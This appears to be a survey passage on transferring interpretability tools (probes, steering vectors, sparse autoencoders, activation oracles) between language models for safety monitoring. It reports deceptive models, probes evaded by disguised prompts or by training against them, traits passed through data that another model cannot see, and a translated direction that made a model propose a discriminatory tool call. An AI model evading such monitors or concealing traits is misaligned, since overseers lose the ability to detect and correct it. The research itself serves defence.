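A feature's label stays correct only if the translated feature responds to the same cues in the new model. *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (Chen, Merullo and colleagues, 2025) moved whole sparse autoencoders from small models to larger ones in the same family by fitting an affine map in each direction. One map takes the larger model's hidden state into the small model's space, where the autoencoder finds its features, and the other takes the reconstruction back.

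The translated autoencoders did better than random ones but clearly worse than those trained on the larger model. Chen and colleagues report that autoencoders translated from Gemma-2-2B to Gemma-2-9B left 21 to 42% of the variance unexplained. One cause is that the small model's hidden states have fewer dimensions, so its autoencoder covers only part of the larger model's space. It has no features for concepts that only the larger model has learned. However, training that started from the translated autoencoder reached high accuracy with 30 to 50% less computation.

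Chen and colleagues found that transfer quality also differed noticeably between features for meaning and features for text structure. Even between McCann's two copies of one small model, many features responded to different inputs after translation. A translated label is therefore a reasonable first guess about what a feature detects, but someone still has to check it on the new model.

Translating a model's hidden states into another model's and back is a poor test of whether the second model can use the translated states. When Chen and colleagues translated Gemma-2-2B's states into the larger model's and back, the small model's prediction error rose by less than 1%, but the larger model's error rose by 39% when it had to continue from the translated states. They had trained the two maps to undo each other, and maps can do that without producing states that the larger model can use.

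### Reading one model's states through another

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about a model's hidden states in ordinary language. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) found that such oracles matched or beat other interpretability methods on auditing tests. But an oracle doesn't usually read an unrelated model. As *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) explains, the oracle is a fine-tuned copy of the model it reads, so it starts with the same coordinates for its representations.

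An oracle built for an old model could read a new one only if the map between the two models preserved nearly the whole arrangement of hidden states, because nobody knows beforehand what the oracle will be asked. *VERS* (Vitenko, 2026) tested this kind of transfer with a similar system built for Qwen3-1.7B, in which one part describes a hidden state in words and another rebuilds the state from the description. On the small model's own states, the rebuilt versions accounted for 63% of the variance. Vitenko then mapped the states of larger Qwen3 models into the small model's space, ran them through the system, and mapped the rebuilt states back. The variance accounted for fell to 33% for the 8-billion-parameter model and 39% for the 30-billion-parameter one. Mapping the states there and back without the description gave 58% and 69%, so both the mapping and the description lost information.

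Even those percentages may overstate what an overseer would learn, because a description can score well just by reflecting the text the model has read. Vitenko therefore looked at points where the small and large models had read the same text but differed in how likely they were to start doubting their reasoning. Differences between the descriptions correlated with this difference in likelihood at only 0.07 to 0.19, so the descriptions contained very little information about the larger model beyond the text it had read.

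Activation oracles have problems even with the model they were built to read. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) report that oracles can invent details and give vague answers, and that it is hard to tell whether an oracle has read the model's state or only recovered the input text. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) found that the confidence an oracle states may not reflect the uncertainty in its own activations. Translating activations between models would add further errors.

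### Moving a corrective intervention

A probe used as an alarm only has to read something that correlates with the property, whether or not the model uses it, while an intervention has to change something that later layers use. Suppose a model marks a true sentence by adding 1 to the first coordinate of its hidden state, and sentence length shifts the first two coordinates by equal amounts. Subtracting the second coordinate from the first cancels out length, so (1, −1) is a perfect probe for truth. But adding (1, −1) to a hidden state also lowers the second coordinate, which has nothing to do with truth, so (1, 0) is the better steering vector.

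Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared probing and steering in three language models. Steering with the best truthfulness probe changed the models' preference for true answers only 21 to 64% as much as steering with the average difference between their representations of true and false answers, at the same side effect on unrelated text. They then translated both kinds of direction between the models with linear maps fitted on ordinary text. Translated probes kept 81 to 91% of the above-chance AUROC of the target model's own probes. Translated steering vectors kept 44 to 93% of the effect of the target's own vectors, and did worse than the probes in 11 of 12 comparisons. Nine of the 12 were inconclusive by rules set in advance, so the advantage for probes is only a tendency.

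One of their vectors is close to a corrective intervention, because it makes a model more likely to answer "I don't know" when it is uncertain. The target model's own vector changed an extra 18 to 44% of the model's uncertain wrong answers to "I don't know". Translated vectors achieved 30 to 79% of that gain, while translated probes for the same property kept 89 to 96% of their performance.

Other results support the same conclusion. Alpman and Altun studied only reading after their early attempts to write translated states into models failed their criteria. In Nyoma's study, adding the deception direction to a model's hidden states produced incoherent text instead of plausible lies in all eight tests, and subtracting it never restored the truth. Those tests were within one model, however.

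Some interventions carry over between networks. *PRISM* (Bonás, Almeida and colleagues, 2026) translated a direction linked to unsafe tool calls from smaller models to larger ones with up to 70 billion parameters. The researchers fitted the maps only on harmless requests but chose the strength of the intervention on the larger model, so the method still requires access to that model for testing. In one example, a 14-billion-parameter model refused a request to reject job candidates from public schools and poor neighbourhoods. After the researchers added the translated direction, it proposed a tool call that did the filtering. Subtracting a direction of this kind is meant to make a model safer, so the same map could transfer either a safeguard or an attack.

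Vitenko used a translated vector to shorten models' step-by-step reasoning. It cut the text by 30 to 35% in models with up to 235 billion parameters. In the two models where Vitenko tested both, the translated vector cut more text than a native one built by a standard method from the model's own states. The larger models lost less than one percentage point of accuracy on school-level problems but 3 to 6 points on competition problems, so testing an intervention only on easy tasks can miss the harm it does.

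Vitenko also tried to prevent the loss of accuracy by using a probe to decide when to switch off the intervention. In the small model, the probe could predict with an AUROC of 0.84 when the model was about to make a check that would correct an error. But switching off the intervention at those moments preserved no more accuracy than switching it off at random.

### Why a good average can hide a lost concept

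Researchers usually judge a map by the share of variance it explains, but this score hardly changes if the map deletes a rare concept, even though a monitor for that concept could no longer detect it. Suppose a concept is active in 1 input in 10,000 and makes up 10% of the hidden state's variance on those inputs. A map that deletes the concept loses 10% of the variance on one ten-thousandth of the inputs, or 0.001% of the total. If the map explained 90% of the variance before, it now explains 89.999%.

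The concept may also be missing from the data used to fit the map. A random sample of 600 sentences has about a 6% chance of containing at least one example, and a sample of 20,000 would contain about two. Losing the concept would then add almost nothing to the average error, so a fitting method that minimises that error may not preserve it.

Alpman and Altun found a similar effect with ordinary concepts. With 20,000 sentences, flexible maps explained 58 to 66% of the variance in new hidden states, while a scaled rotation explained only 41%. Yet probes translated with the rotation worked better. About 97% of the variance in the hidden states for those sentences lay in a quarter of the directions. An unrestricted linear map shrank the quarter with the least variance seven times as much as the quarter with the most, because errors in low-variance directions add little to the total error. But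 20% of the probe for truth and 40% of a probe for mathematics problems lay outside the high-variance quarter.

A rotation can also lose information. Alpman and Altun fitted one on 600 sentences, so it could cover at most 599 directions, while the models' hidden states had between 2,560 and 4,096 dimensions. The rotation drops anything outside the directions it covers.

Averages over concepts can mislead in the same way. Chen and colleagues translated steering vectors that make a model answer in a chosen language. The translated vector worked about as well as the model's own for some languages and hardly at all for others. Few languages fell in between, so an average across all of them would describe almost none of them.

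AUROC also doesn't show how a monitor performs at the threshold where it raises an alarm. With the threshold set to flag 5% of safe prompts, Alpman and Altun's translated probe caught 81% of the harmful requests in XSTest, and the target's own probe caught 86%. If 1 request in 10,000 were harmful, then in a million requests the translated probe would catch 81 of the 100 harmful ones and also flag about 50,000 safe ones. When attackers had 20 attempts to disguise a malicious prompt, a translated probe's AUROC fell only from 0.99 to 0.95. But at a threshold that flagged 1% of safe prompts, it caught 50% of the attacks, compared with 83% for the target's own probe.

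### Behaviour that the fitting data lacks

Even a common behaviour can be absent from the text used to fit a map. Sadeghi and Becker's maps explained 48 to 70% of the variance on ordinary text but only 13 to 47% on the texts about truth and sentiment. More varied data can help. When Alpman and Altun replaced their 600 sentences of prose with 600 drawn from prose, code, dialogue and ten other languages, the AUROC of a translated probe for prompt injections (instructions hidden in a model's input) rose from 0.78 to 0.89 on an unfamiliar collection.

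This remedy is harder to apply to deception, because researchers can't collect hidden states from deceptions that haven't happened yet. They can collect hidden states from models trained to deceive, but a model that learns to deceive on its own might represent deception differently. They also need to fit the map on different examples from those used to define the probe or steering vector, which Huang and colleagues didn't do in their main experiments.

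### Drift after further training

Probes for harmful requests kept working in one study after the models were trained further, though further training may break a monitor. Tsatsos took probes from four base models and applied them, without a translation map, to two successors of each, the developer's chat model and a model trained on the reasoning of a stronger one. The direction separating harmful from harmless requests had turned by 17 to 35 degrees, but the probes' AUROC on XSTest changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. Probes trained on the successors scored about 0.01 to 0.03 higher than the transferred ones.

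The threshold was less stable, which a developer who checked only the AUROC would have missed. On a second collection, the probes wrongly flagged 29 to 42% of harmless but dangerous-sounding requests in the base models, and 38 to 68% in the successors that had learned from the stronger model.

Probes transfer less well in the opposite direction, from chat models to base models. In *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026), probes for harmful content trained on chat models had AUROCs of 0.94 and 1.00, which fell to 0.72 and 0.70 on the corresponding base models. Safety training had apparently strengthened the signal the probes detect. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) found that steering vectors that improve mathematical reasoning mostly still helped when moved between the base, chat and mathematics versions of a model.

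In all these cases, the further training was unrelated to the monitor. Nyoma lists as an open question whether a probe would still work after training that rewards a model for avoiding detection.

### What subliminal learning adds

In subliminal learning, one model passes a trait to another through data that seems unrelated to that trait. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) gives the example of a teacher model that has a strong preference for cats and generates sequences of numbers. A student model trained only on those numbers can develop the same preference. Cloud and colleagues reported the effect in 2025. They found it when the teacher and student started from the same model, but generally not when they started from different models.

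This suggests that the signal in the numbers depends on details of the shared starting weights. If it depended only on representations that all capable models share, a student from another family should also learn the trait. An overseer who used a different model to inspect the data might therefore find nothing wrong with it.

The evidence is limited, however. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* found that the effect appeared only with LoRA, which trains a small addition to the weights, and disappeared when training updated all the student's weights. The effect was strongest when the addition was medium-sized, and it depended on details such as whether training and testing used the same system prompt. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that related traits form clusters, so part of the signal isn't specific to one trait. These experiments also concern how training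 data changes a model's weights, so they don't show that a fitted map would fail to translate the trait once a model has it.

### Whether convergence makes interpretability solvable

Trask argues that convergence makes interpretability "probably solvable". Trask starts from the swaps in which Cheng and colleagues made one model use another's hidden state for a country, and reasons that if we can transplant concepts between networks, we must know where they are, and they must be stable and organised enough to manage. In Trask's view, developers could then build AI systems that are very capable at good things and incapable of bad ones.

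If models arrange concepts in similar ways, research on one model can guide research on the next. Interpretability research would then be more worthwhile, because its findings would stay useful after a model is replaced. The results for harmful requests show that such transfer already works for some properties.

But the rotation moves a whole hidden state, so nobody has to identify which part of it stands for France. Researchers can use translation to extend an interpretation they already have to a second model, but not to find one in the first place. If nobody knows how the first model represents deception, even a perfect map won't show them how the second one does. If they have mislabelled a feature in the first model, they will mislabel its counterpart in the second.

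The evidence is also much too narrow to support the conclusion. The swaps involved only simple facts, and fewer than half worked. Something that matters for safety could also lie in the parts of a representation that models don't share. Mahner and colleagues found that these parts were large and hard to interpret in vision models.

Removing a dangerous capability is even harder. Developers would have to find everything that contributes to it and show that the useful capabilities don't depend on the same parts. Replacing Germany with France doesn't test whether they can do either. Vitenko's failed attempt to spare the useful checks shows that, even within one small model, researchers can be better at reading representations than at controlling them.

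### Checks for a translated monitor

A translated monitor should pass these checks on the target model before anyone relies on it.

1. Compare it with cheaper alternatives: a probe trained on a few dozen labelled examples from the target, a classifier that sees only the text, and the same monitor translated with a map fitted on shuffled pairs. Tsatsos's probes beat a text classifier by 0.15 to 0.20 on XSTest, but by as little as 0.03 on the second collection.
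2. Fix the map, the layer and the threshold before the final test, and keep the test examples out of the data used to choose them.
3. For a property of the model, such as sycophancy or deception, take the labels from the target's own behaviour.
4. Test each important concept separately, with examples collected for the purpose. A random sample would contain too few rare cases. If the monitor catches all of 300 independent examples, we can be about 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1% of cases like them.
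5. Include inputs that separate the property from its usual cues, such as lies and honest answers of equal length, or harmless requests that sound dangerous. As with stitched networks, a map can otherwise match one model's cue to a different one in the other.
6. Set the threshold on ordinary traffic to the target model, and work out how many false alarms to expect at the real frequency of the behaviour.
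7. Train a copy of the target to have a hidden bad behaviour, and see whether people who don't know what it is can find it with the monitor. This is the nearest available substitute for a model that deceives on its own, though passing it doesn't guarantee success on the real thing.
8. Have a separate team try to evade the monitor, both by rewording prompts and by training a copy of the target against it.
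9. If the plan includes an intervention, test that separately. Compare it with the target's own steering vector at the same side effect, and include hard tasks.
10. Repeat the tests, including the choice of threshold, whenever the target model receives further training.
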